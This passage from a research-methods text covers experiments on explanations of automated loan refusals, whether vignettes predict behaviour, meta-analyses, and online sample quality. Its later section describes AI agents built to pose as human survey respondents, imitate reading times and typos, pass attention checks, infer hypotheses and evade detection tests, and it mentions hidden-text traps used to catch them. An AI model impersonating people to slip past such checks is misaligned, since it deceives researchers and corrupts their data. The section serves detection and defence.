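In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to scores. They wanted to know whether a more favourable score improves an applicant's chances at a selective American university, but deliberately showing admissions officers a worse score would have been wrong. So they trained two similarly accurate models and randomly chose which one's score the officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. Showing officers the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

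Lee and colleagues note that the data rule out effects of more than about one percentage point. But roughly 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect would still change an applicant's chances by about a quarter. They also acknowledge that the design disadvantaged applicants who happened to get the less favourable score.

Two other designs respect people's right to an explanation. The bank can send everyone the full explanation and randomly offer some people more, such as a phone call or a tool for trying out changes to their application. Or, if its current letter is already adequate and it can't introduce a better one everywhere at once, it can randomly choose which branches get the new letter first.

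These designs cannot measure how much better an explanation is than no explanation, so that comparison has to come from vignettes and games. Two adequate letters are also likely to differ less in their effects than a letter with an explanation and one without, so comparing them takes more people. Detecting a fall in the appeal rate from 5 to 4.5 percent takes about 28,400 people per group, about four times as many as detecting a fall to 4 percent.

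Consent is harder to obtain in a field experiment than in a laboratory, because people who know about the test may behave differently. Atreja and colleagues did not tell the banned users about their test. The researchers' university ethics board waived consent, and the moderators agreed on the users' behalf. But the moderators stood to gain from a lighter workload, and a bank that wants fewer appeals would be even less suited to agree on behalf of the people it refuses. An independent ethics board or a consumer organisation would represent them better. Either could also require the bank to stop the test if one letter proves clearly worse, and to reopen the appeal period for everyone who received that letter.

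## Whether answers to hypothetical scenarios predict behaviour

A field experiment on loan refusals can require more than 13,000 applicants and a bank willing to take part, so researchers often use vignettes to predict what people would do. *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024) cites a review of 441 vignette experiments, 45 percent of which aimed to approximate actual behaviour.

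Hypothetical bias is the difference between people's answers about an imagined choice and their behaviour when the same choice is real. It can arise because an imagined choice has no consequences, because a short text leaves out details that would affect the real choice, or because people describe what they think they ought to do.

### Level, size and direction

Suppose a bank wants to know how many refused applicants will appeal, and whether giving reasons changes that number. The invented figures below show three ways a survey could mislead the bank.

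| | Appeals without reasons | Appeals with reasons | Effect of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicants | 10% | 6% | −4 points |
| Survey with the wrong level | 40% | 36% | −4 points |
| Survey with the wrong size of effect | 12% | 4% | −8 points |
| Survey with the wrong direction of effect | 6% | 10% | +4 points |

A bank deciding how many staff it needs to process appeals has to know the level. To choose between the letters, it needs only the direction of the effect, so a survey that gets the direction right will lead it to the right choice even if the level or size is wrong. A survey can also match the average and still get the direction wrong. In the last row, the two appeal rates average 8 percent, as they do for real applicants, but a bank that wanted fewer appeals would choose the wrong letter.

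### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities let citizens vote on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's sex, age, origin, education, language skills and integration, then voted by secret ballot. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared these votes with survey responses from 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities. They knew what the leaflets said, so they could give survey participants the same information.

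In the real votes, the rejection rate for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than for otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. No other characteristic mattered nearly as much. The survey randomly assigned respondents to one of five formats, and a separate group of students and university staff saw one of the same formats. The table shows how many percentage points the estimates of 21 effects differed from those in the real votes.

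| Format | Average error | Largest error | Participants who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants side by side in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in short texts | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in a short text | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two applicants in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | – |
| The same forced choice, students and staff | 7 | 28 | – |

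The single short text most resembled the leaflets and is perhaps the most common kind of vignette, yet participants who read it showed no significant bias against any nationality. Hainmueller and colleagues think many participants were not paying attention and simply accepted everyone, which would make every effect look smaller.

That probably explains only part of the difference. If the penalty is 17 points when 44 percent of participants reject at least one applicant, it should still be about 11 points (17 × 28 / 44) when only 28 percent do. People may also be more reluctant to reject a foreigner when they judge one person at a time.

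Even the best format underestimated the rejection rate: it predicted that voters would reject 21 percent of the real applicants, but they rejected 37 percent. The match between the effects is still impressive because the survey took place in 2014, more than ten years after the last vote.

### German employers and their own answers

Forster and Neugebauer found almost the reverse. In 2022, they sent 3,002 fictitious applications for apprenticeships to German employers and recorded which employers invited the applicant to an interview or test. Eight weeks later, they invited the same employers to a survey, and the 480 who completed it each judged eight similar fictitious applicants.

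The overall invitation rate in the survey was close to that in the field, at 59 percent of applicants compared with 54 percent, but the estimated effects of applicants' characteristics were wrong. A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points in the field and by 0.1 points in the survey. In the field, applicants who had dropped out of university did better than those who had never started by 2.8 points, a non-significant difference, but in the survey they did 5 points worse.

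Employers may have hidden their discrimination, but that would not explain the result for dropouts, whom they could reject without embarrassment. Forster and Neugebauer had expected answers to predict behaviour better among people who worked through the survey slowly or were little inclined to give socially desirable answers, but neither group's answers came closer to what employers did in the field.

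### Were the two experiments comparable?

In *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, Pickett (2025) argues that the two experiments differed in so many ways that we can learn nothing about vignettes by comparing them. Forster and Neugebauer replied in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* (2025).

The most serious objection concerns the range of applicants. The fictitious applicants in the field all had average grades and similar family backgrounds, while in the survey these details varied. An employer comparing good grades with poor ones may pay less attention to names. Pickett calculates that only 310 of the 3,840 profiles in the survey had a combination of grades, background and education that also occurred in the field. Forster and Neugebauer concede that the argument has "some validity", but point out that their applicants in the field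 also competed with real ones, whose qualifications they could not control. They had added weaker applicants to the survey to imitate that competition. This is reasonable, but they cannot show that the imitation was close enough to answer the objection.

Pickett also objects that the names and photos differed between the survey and the field experiment. Forster and Neugebauer reanalysed the survey with controls for each, and the effect of a Turkish name stayed close to zero. The few names they used in the field could still have been unusual, but earlier field research in Germany had found a similar penalty. They also used the same photos with German and Turkish names, so neither the names nor the photos are likely to explain the difference.

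Another objection is that employers in the survey knew researchers could identify them, but a test of vignettes should include the effect of that knowledge. People who answer a survey always know that someone is studying them, which is one of the reasons to doubt that vignettes predict behaviour. Pickett's point about repeated contact is better. Many employers had invited a fictitious applicant who then turned them down or did not reply, and this could have affected their answers eight weeks later. Surveying some employers who had received no application would have shown whether it did.

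The objections weaken the conclusion that employers answered differently because the applicants were hypothetical. But a researcher with only this survey, which was more realistic than most, would still have found no discrimination against applicants with Turkish names. Even so, one study is not enough to support Forster and Neugebauer's original conclusion that vignettes are unsuited to studying hiring.

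### People who said they would

In *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?*, Petzold and Wolbring (2019) randomly divided 280 students into two groups. One group received an email about a scholarship that was obviously meant for someone else. The other saw a picture of such an email and rated how likely they would be to tell the sender about the mistake. About 67 percent of the ratings were at the top of the scale, but only 38 percent of those who received the email replied. Some of the real emails may have ended up in spam folders, which would exaggerate the gap.

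The survey was better at predicting effects. Students were more likely both to reply and to say they would reply when the scholarship was worth €897 a month instead of €100. Whether the intended recipient had an Arabic or a German name made no significant difference in either group. This is only a weak test of whether the survey predicts the size of effects, because the larger scholarship's effect on real replies could plausibly be between 3 and 38 percentage points.

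Asking people about real situations instead of hypothetical ones would not fully close the gap between what they say they will do and what they do. Petzold and Wolbring cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of only 0.47 between intentions and behaviour, so people often fail to do what they sincerely plan.

Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, compared people's answers to hypothetical scenarios with what the same people later did. In 2022, Hungarian members of an online panel rated how willing they would be to give researchers their social media data under various conditions. Nine months later, the researchers invited them to donate that data. Of the 769 eligible people, 62 percent consented and 21 percent donated their data. The correlation between willingness and donation was 0.28. Among those who had given the highest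 possible rating, 35 percent donated, compared with 8 percent of those who had given the lowest.

To donate, people had to request files from Facebook and Google, download them and upload them again, and 24 percent of the sample gave up during this step. Personality and attitudes to privacy predicted who was willing, while education was a much better predictor of who donated. The model's estimated donation rate was under 10 percent for the least educated and over 30 percent for graduates. Appeals may work similarly. A bank that only asked customers whether they would appeal could miss that those with less education are just as willing but less likely to complete the form.

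However, the study tests whether ratings predict behaviour, not whether the factors varied in the vignettes have the same effects on real behaviour. A higher payment made people more willing in the vignettes, but the researchers did not vary the basic offer in the real request, so the study doesn't show whether a higher payment would also have increased donations.

### Dividing other people's pay

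Hypothetical answers were much closer to real ones in *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025). The experiment asked 1,602 American adults to divide monthly earnings between two people who differed in characteristics such as education and working hours. Half the participants, chosen at random, were told that one of the people they would see was real, and that one participant's decision would set this person's pay for a month. Hufe and Weishaar had hired this person, who could earn between $500 and $5,700.

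All participants answered the same five questions. For each question, the researchers averaged the difference in pay that each group chose between the two people, then compared the two averages. The averages were $8 to $264 apart, and none of these gaps was statistically significant. The data are still compatible with somewhat larger effects, since the plausible range for the question with the $264 gap runs from a reduction of about $810 to an increase of about $280.

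The expected stakes were also small. About 800 people made an average of seven decisions each in the real-person condition, and only one of those roughly 5,600 decisions counted. The variable pay of up to $5,200 was therefore worth less than a dollar per decision on average. Participants may have treated the real version as nearly hypothetical too.

A simpler reason for the agreement is that participants were onlookers with nothing to gain or lose in either version, so they could say what they thought was fair. Their individual answers were fairly noisy, with a correlation of 0.56 when they answered the same questions again about a week later, but this does not bias the averages.

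### Norms and costs

*When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* (Möller and Petzold, 2026) reviews 16 validation studies to try to explain why some vignettes predict behaviour and others do not. It classifies each study by how strong the social norms were and how much the behaviour required people to give up. Möller and Petzold conclude that when norms are weak or people have little to give up, surveys often identify what influences behaviour but overstate how common it is. When norms are strong and people have a lot to give up, surveys get both wrong. For example, people can easily say that they would treat everyone equally, but may not do so when it means giving something up.

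The table applies this idea to the studies above. The ratings of norms and costs are rough.

| Decision | Norms | Cost of acting | Effects in the survey | Level in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on citizenship | Strong | Low | Right in the best format | Wrong |
| Inviting an applicant with a Turkish name | Strong | High | Wrong | Nearly right |
| Inviting a university dropout | Weak | High | Wrong | Nearly right |
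| Replying to a stray email | Moderate | Low | Right direction | Wrong |
| Donating data | Moderate | High | Not tested | Wrong |
| Dividing other people's pay | Strong | None | Right, as far as tested | Right, as far as tested |

The framework explains the results for emails and Turkish names fairly well, and it fits the pay study, in which participants gave up nothing by being fair. But it does not explain why the employer survey was wrong about dropouts, where norms are weak, or why it got the overall level nearly right. It also cannot explain the differences between formats in Switzerland, because the norms and the burden of voting were the same whether participants saw one applicant or two.

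The classifications are also disputable. Petzold and Wolbring counted the Swiss votes among decisions with few normative expectations, whereas Hainmueller and colleagues described naturalisation as a sensitive issue on which people might hide their prejudices. Anyone who knows the results can choose the classification that fits them. A better test would classify new decisions before comparing survey answers with behaviour.

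The framework makes plausible predictions about explanations. Appealing against a refusal takes effort but carries little social pressure, so a vignette might correctly show which letter leads to more appeals while exaggerating their number. A loan officer who suspects that a prediction is discriminatory faces strong norms and possible repercussions at work, so her survey answers may be a poor guide to whether she would overrule it.

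### Imagined and experienced automated decisions

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people either to imagine an automated refusal or to actually receive it, with the same explanation in both cases. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a review of why people avoid algorithms, lists the relation between hypothetical situations and real life as one of two open questions. Logg and Schlund propose in a 2024 preprint, cited in *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, that the difference between hypothetical and real judgments can explain why people avoid algorithms in some studies and prefer them in others.

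In Chugunova and Luhan's study, which used real money, people preferred algorithms. This fits the idea, since it contradicts earlier findings. But their task also differed from those in earlier studies, so real stakes may not explain the different result.

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing a real decision, because their crowd workers believed that an algorithm had judged their own work records. But the study had no comparison group that only imagined passing or failing, so it can't show whether the outcome and the algorithm's error rates affect ratings as much when people imagine a decision as when they believe it is real.

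A lending game like the ones described earlier could provide the missing comparison. Half the participants, chosen at random, would apply for a small loan in real coins, and a real rule would refuse some of the applications. The other half would read about the same game and refusals, then say how fair the refusals were and what they would do next. Within each half, some would get a placebo explanation and others a counterfactual.

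The researcher could then compare how many people apply again with how many say they would, and check whether the counterfactual has the same effect in both halves. The second comparison tests an interaction, so detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two effects on fairness ratings would take about 1,400 refusals. Even if the results matched, the vignette would have been checked only against a refusal worth a few cents.

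### Questions a vignette can and cannot answer

| Question | How well a vignette can answer it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do onlookers think a rule for allocating daycare places is fair? | Probably well | Hufe and Weishaar |
| Which of two letters do onlookers think is fairer? | Probably well for the direction, less well for the size | Hainmueller and colleagues |
| Does an applicant's origin influence a loan officer? | Poorly | Forster and Neugebauer |
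| How many refused applicants will appeal? | Poorly | Kmetty and Stefkovics; Petzold and Wolbring |
| Will applicants read the explanation? | Hardly at all | Students who could ask an adviser for reasons |

Vignettes are most useful when researchers want to study the judgment itself. If an authority asks whether the public considers a rule fair, an onlooker's rating answers the question directly, without having to predict behaviour. Forster and Neugebauer also recommend vignettes for this purpose. The evidence is indirect, however, because Hufe and Weishaar's participants judged pay rather than automated decisions. Their results also don't show whether people who call a system unfair will do anything about it.

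Predicting how someone will react to her own refusal is harder. The applicant for the roof loan has a leaking roof, and she may be too angry, ashamed or busy looking for another lender to think about the wording of a letter. A participant who imagines being her can concentrate on the letter. The effect of a good letter may therefore look larger in a vignette than it really is, though it could also look smaller if people only care about reasons when something has actually gone wrong.

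Vignettes are particularly bad at showing whether people would read an explanation, because participants read it as part of the task. If only half of real recipients read the reasons, the 1.22-point gain that Henning and Langenbach found for automated decisions would shrink to an average of 0.61, even if the vignette predicted the gain among readers exactly.

### Making vignettes more predictive

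Showing two cases side by side has the best evidence behind it, since it halved the average error in the Swiss survey compared with showing a single short text. This is somewhat surprising, because voters decided on one applicant at a time. But each Swiss pair showed two applicants, and showing two explanations of the same refusal would probably exaggerate how much style matters. Researchers could instead show pairs of refused applicants whose letters contain the same kind of explanation, which might keep participants attentive without inviting them to compare styles.

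Answers also seem to predict behaviour better when participants have faced the decision themselves. With the same forced-choice format, the average error was 4 points among Swiss voters and 7 among students and university staff. This suggests recruiting people who have recently applied for credit for a study of loan refusals. But experience doesn't guarantee accurate answers. In the German survey, 94 percent of participants were responsible for selecting apprentices, alone or with colleagues, and their answers still did not match what employers had done.

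The evidence for making vignettes more lifelike is weaker. Forster and Neugebauer used cover letters, CVs, school certificates and photos instead of a short text. Their results did not improve, even among the 61 percent of recruiters who said the applicants closely resembled those they usually see. In Switzerland, a table worked better than text that looked like the real leaflet. None of these studies compared video or role play with plain text, so those forms of immersion may still help.

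Matching the conditions of the real choice may matter more than matching its appearance. In the data donation study, ratings of the vignettes that offered a payment close to the real one explained about 11 percent of the variation in how far people got, compared with 8 percent for the average rating across all vignettes. The improvement is small, but it takes no extra work if the researcher already knows the real conditions. A vignette about appeals should therefore mention the actual deadline, the length of the form and the documents applicants need.

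Researchers can also add a real action at the end of a vignette, such as opening a longer explanation or giving up part of a bonus to support a complaint. This helps only if the action takes about as much effort as the behaviour it represents. In the donation study, consenting was a real action, but two thirds of those who consented never delivered their data. Clicking a button marked "appeal" is closer to giving consent than to completing an appeal.

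The studies give no fixed percentage by which researchers could reduce all stated intentions to correct for hypothetical bias. The real rate was 92 percent of the predicted one for job invitations (54 against 59), 80 percent for accepted citizenship applications (63 against 79) and 57 percent for replies to emails (38 against 67). A bank that needs to know how many people will appeal would do better to send the new letter to a small random group of refused applicants and count the appeals.

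## Pooled results, study quality and the reliability of online samples

A bank that can't run its own test has to rely on earlier experiments, most of which are too small to settle much individually. A meta-analysis converts their results to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to precise studies:

weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

SE is the standard error of a study's estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across studies. When this variation, called heterogeneity, is large, the average may not describe any particular situation well. Researchers often report I², the share of the variation in results that chance doesn't explain. Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, which makes the average too high. Adding studies that have gone through the same selection doesn't help. One warning sign is larger effects in small studies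 than in large ones.

### Explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found an average correlation of 0.196 (95 percent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218) between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. The relationship is weak, with explainability accounting for about 4 percent of the variation in trust.

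The narrow interval describes only the average correlation. I² was 78 percent and τ² was 0.009, which makes τ about 0.095. True correlations in individual settings would therefore mostly lie between about 0.01 and 0.38, so a bank could find almost no relationship or a fairly substantial one.

A correlation also doesn't show whether trust rises when a bank adds an explanation. If people rate both the explainability and the trustworthiness of the same system, those who like it may give it high marks for both. Atf and Lewis started with 1,305 search results and excluded studies that did not report the necessary statistics, which may have removed some with disappointing results. They checked for publication bias only by looking at a plot of the results, which is a weak test.

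### Explanations and correct decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people chose between two answers, one of which was known to be correct. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
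| Prediction and explanation, against prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. If participants' accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is less than one point. By the formula used earlier for vignettes, a single experiment would need about 1,940 people per group to detect it. Marusich and colleagues had far fewer participants. They also found that persuasive explanations made decision times longer and more variable, a drawback that accuracy scores don't measure.

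Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool from medical research, which covers problems such as unclear randomisation, exclusions after randomisation and selective reporting. The gain from explanations over predictions alone was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias.

| Risk of bias | Average effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) |
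| High | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |

The differences between the three groups are statistically significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. However, only four studies were high-risk, and they may also have used tasks in which explanations help more. Haag calls the effect in the middle group significant, which is hard to reconcile with its interval, which includes zero.

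The low-risk group may still include some biased studies. Haag counted a study as low-risk if its only problem was that it had no published analysis plan, because such plans are uncommon in this field. A statistical test showed no sign of publication bias, but it can't rule out selective reporting within studies.

Feature-based explanations had an average effect of 0.11, explanations with similar examples 0.07, and counterfactual explanations −0.02. These differences were not significant, and the interval for counterfactual explanations runs from −0.26 to 0.21. The result applies to users such as loan officers, not to refused applicants.

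### Learning whether the system was right

Experiments that do not tell participants the outcome of each case may understate how much explanations can help people make decisions. Suppose a system often gives an employment gap as its main reason for predicting that a borrower will default. A loan officer who learns the outcomes may notice that most of these borrowers repaid, and start to overrule the system when it gives this reason. If she never learns them, she cannot tell this reason from a better one, and it may only make a wrong prediction more convincing.

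Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, looked for this pattern in 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled in 2024. They measured synergy, which is how much better people and an AI system perform together than the better of the two performs alone. If an officer is right 70 percent of the time, the system 80 percent and the two together 77 percent, synergy is negative, even though the system helped the officer. An explanation can therefore improve decisions, as in Haag's comparison, without producing positive synergy.

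Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the right answer during the main task.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Among studies with explanations, those with feedback had synergy 0.60 standard deviations higher (interval 0 to 0.94). Among studies without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback mattered. The clearest result is the negative synergy when people had explanations but no feedback. Positive synergy with both explanations and feedback is less certain, since the interval includes zero.

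These comparisons can't prove that feedback caused the difference, because none of the studies assigned it at random. Vaccaro and colleagues found positive synergy when people were better at the task than the AI. If studies with feedback happened to use such tasks more often, they would show higher synergy even if nobody learned anything. Also, only five of the publications with feedback that Berger and colleagues list used explanations, and one of the five supplied 36 of their 65 effect sizes.

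Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, even though participants got feedback. However, 20 decisions may have been too few to learn from. A proper test would randomise both feedback and explanations and track accuracy over many decisions.

Feedback in an experiment can also be unrealistically good. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and a loan officer who turns down everyone with an employment gap will never learn that some of them would have repaid. Immediate feedback on every case is more like a training course, which a bank could build from old loans with known outcomes.

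### Attention checks, exclusions and preregistration

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it can answer. *Social validation of post-treatment outcomes of adults who stutter*, an online study of how listeners judge speech, asked people for their favourite colour but told them to select green, and asked whether they agreed that they swam across the Atlantic to work every day. Comprehension checks tested whether participants understood the instructions and the terms of payment. Of the 1,141 people who started, 31 failed a check and were left out of the analysis.

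The share of participants who pass screening questions depends on where they were recruited. In *Online panels in social science research* (2019), 94.1 percent of participants from the crowd work platform Mechanical Turk passed, compared with 68.3 percent from a service that draws on market research panels. But a high pass rate may partly reflect practice. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* cites evidence that attention checks have become less effective because so many studies use them.

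Researchers usually exclude people who fail a check, but doing so after participants have seen different versions can make the versions appear to differ in effect when they don't. In this invented example, two groups of 200 people judge a refusal, and only one group reads an explanation. In each group, 100 careful readers rate the refusal's fairness 5 out of 7 and 100 careless readers rate it 4, so the explanation has no effect.

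| | Careful readers | Careless readers | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, nobody excluded | 100 | 100 | 4.50 |
| Explanation, before exclusions | 100 | 100 | 4.50 |
| Explanation, after a quiz on its content removes 60 people | 100 | 40 | 4.71 |

The explanation appears to raise fairness ratings by 0.21 points, although it changed nobody's mind. Such a quiz also excludes people who did not understand the explanation, which makes a confusing explanation look better. Researchers can avoid both problems by checking attention before assigning participants to groups. They can also publish the results for all participants alongside the results after exclusions.

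Preregistration means publicly recording the hypotheses, sample size, measures and exclusion rules before collecting data. A researcher with three optional exclusion rules can analyse eight versions of the same data and report the most impressive one. If the rules were preregistered, readers can see whether the researcher departed from them.

Chan's preregistration for the lending experiment is unusually detailed. Participants had to pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, at the start and again near the end. Chan also planned to look for people who took more than twice as long on the second test as on the first. Another question was hidden from people but readable by automated programs. Chan planned to exclude anyone who failed the bot detection or the attention check from the final sample.

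Registering these rules stops a researcher from choosing convenient ones later, but it doesn't remove the bias from late exclusions. By the second CAPTCHA, only some participants had read an explanation, and reading it could have made them slower or more tired. Comparing the number of exclusions in each group would help show whether this was a problem.

### Crowd workers, professionals and refused applicants

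Even attentive participants may behave differently from a system's intended users. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of how people evaluate tutoring, cites a finding that non-experts are more prone to overreliance because they are less able to judge whether an answer is correct. Crowd workers may therefore follow more of a lending system's mistakes than experienced loan officers would. But loan officers could do worse in some ways, for example if years of routine have made them overconfident.

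Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for studying basic reactions, such as whether people can read a chart. A study of whether an explanation helps loan officers use their knowledge of lending needs loan officers as participants. People who have recently been refused credit are a better choice than crowd workers for studying reactions to a refusal, though they may be angrier than the average applicant.

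Researchers who advertise for people with rare experiences attract impostors. Suppose 2 percent of an online panel's 1,000 members were refused a mortgage last year, and 5 percent of the others would lie to get into a paid study. The researcher gets 20 genuine participants and 49 impostors, so impostors make up 71 percent of the sample. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking about many experiences in an earlier survey, without revealing which answer qualifies people for the paid study.

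Many impostors are people rather than software. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Litman's finding of a global industry of people who fill in surveys for money. Respondents who looked like bots were often people in other countries who spoke little English. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* lists other signs that researchers recruiting professionals can watch for: email addresses built to the same pattern, refusal to give professional details and responses from outside the recruitment area.

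### Answers written by AI

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) describes an AI agent that Westwood built to complete surveys on its own. The agent takes on an invented person's age, education and income, remembers its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times and typing mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It could also answer comprehension questions about a vignette.

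When Westwood gave the agent a well-known political science experiment, it identified the purpose in 85 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the version. An agent that identifies the hypothesis may produce the expected result. If an explanation has no effect on real people but agents rate explained refusals 2 points fairer than unexplained ones, the measured effect would be 0.12 points when agents supply 6 percent of the answers and 0.8 points when they supply 40 percent.

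Westwood showed that such an agent can work but did not show how common agents are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping an account on a panel that checks identities and monitors behaviour over time. This distinction is sound, although one of these researchers works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the agent's code.

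Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement so far of AI agents answering online surveys, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that flagged many agents but few people. Analysing typing patterns worked best. Other tests used hidden instructions that only software would read, or questions that are hard for people but easy for AI. The five did not include the ordinary attention check.

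Of the people tested in person, 2.4 percent failed any of the five tests. On seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. These are not exact rates of AI use, because people at home may also paste text or look up answers. The samples were small, with 76 to 205 people per platform.

Participants from Mechanical Turk rated the use of AI to complete surveys as significantly more ethical than the people tested in person did. The difference was no longer significant once Zhang and colleagues removed the responses flagged as suspicious.

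A study funded by Prolific found far less AI use. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 percent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific's detection tool had correctly classified all 249 test surveys, but Westwood points out that outside researchers can't check the tool. Both studies found by far the highest rate on Mechanical Turk, which has since stopped accepting new customers.

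AI agents that answer surveys may become harder to detect. One agent evaded the four detection tests it was tried on, though its designer knew all the tests. It cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so using it would have lost money. That could change if AI becomes cheaper to run.

Participants who ask a chatbot for help are harder to detect than AI agents that complete the whole study. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45 percent of participants in a pilot on Prolific tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but many answers looked machine-written. Rilla and colleagues also warn that people may behave differently in a game just because they suspect their partner is using AI.

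In research on explanations, comprehension tests are especially vulnerable to chatbot use. A participant who pastes the explanation and the questions into a chatbot will probably score well whether or not they understood the explanation. Bonuses for correct answers make this more tempting. If participants use chatbots more often when an explanation is long or technical, the explanation that is hardest to understand could get the highest score.

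Rilla and colleagues recommend combining several defences, because each has weaknesses:

- Researchers can ask people not to use AI and block pasting, which reduces AI use but doesn't end it.
- They can show instructions as images or videos, although many AI systems can read these too.
- They can hide instructions in the page. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, for example, used invisible text telling the reader to name hazelnut as a favourite ice cream flavour, and excluded anyone who did.
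- They can collect spoken answers or supervise participants by video, which is more secure but costs more and intrudes on privacy.

Hidden text meant to detect fake participants can also flag blind people, because their screen readers may read it aloud. A bank that tests letters on its own customers faces less risk of fake participants, because it already knows who its customers are.

### Language models as simulated participants

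Some researchers deliberately use AI answers. They tell a language model to respond as, say, a 45-year-old who was refused a bank loan, and repeat this with hundreds of invented people.

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) repeated a study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models in place of people. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but agreement varied with the model and with settings such as how much it remembered. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that this was a single study and did not test whether models can rank several explanations, which designers usually need. It therefore compares 14 newer models with human results from five studies of explanations.

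Its analysis also shows when a model will rank two explanations correctly. Suppose people rate explanation A at 3.9 and explanation B at 3.6. A model that rates both 0.5 points too high still ranks A higher. If it rates A only 0.1 too high and B 0.5 too high, it gives them 4.0 and 4.1 and ranks B higher. The ranking is correct as long as the model's errors for the two explanations differ by less than people's ratings do, so the model is most likely to misrank good explanations when their ratings are close.

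Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared participants simulated by an LLM with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth in the model's judgments. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) simulated twelve real studies of where people first click on a website and concluded that simulating participants can't replace observing people.

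Randomisation can also fail when a model simulates the participants. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that two simulated people with the same description can take on different traits once they see different versions. For instance, a model given a detailed refusal letter might answer as a more educated applicant than one given a short letter. The difference in ratings would then reflect the applicants as well as the letters. Describing each simulated person more fully reduces this problem.

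Simulated participants are still useful for pilots. A simulation might reveal a flaw such as the confusing grade in the German university letters before thousands of people read them. Researchers can also use simulations to test their analysis code or to narrow twenty explanations to three. *ConSim* (2025) uses models to compare explanations on a scale that would be impractical with people, but presents the results as an approximation that can justify later human studies. If a model is wrong in a pilot, the researcher may waste time or discard a good explanation, but the human study can still correct the conclusions about the remaining explanations.

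Using simulations as evidence is much riskier. A model may have read the published study it is asked to reproduce, so reproducing it doesn't show that the model can predict a new one. *Validating language models as study participants* criticises researchers who replicate some human results and then assume the model will work across a whole field. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) proposes a tougher standard, under which a simulated person should predict answers better than a simple table of what people of the same age, gender and so on usually say.

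Simulating more participants doesn't solve the problem either. If a model overstates an explanation's effect, ten thousand simulated applicants will give a very precise estimate that is still too high. Researchers can correct for this by also asking a random sample of real people the same questions. If the simulation shows an effect of 0.6 points, and comparison with the human sample shows that this is 0.2 too high, the corrected estimate is 0.4. The evidence then comes from the human answers, and the simulation can at best make the estimate more precise.
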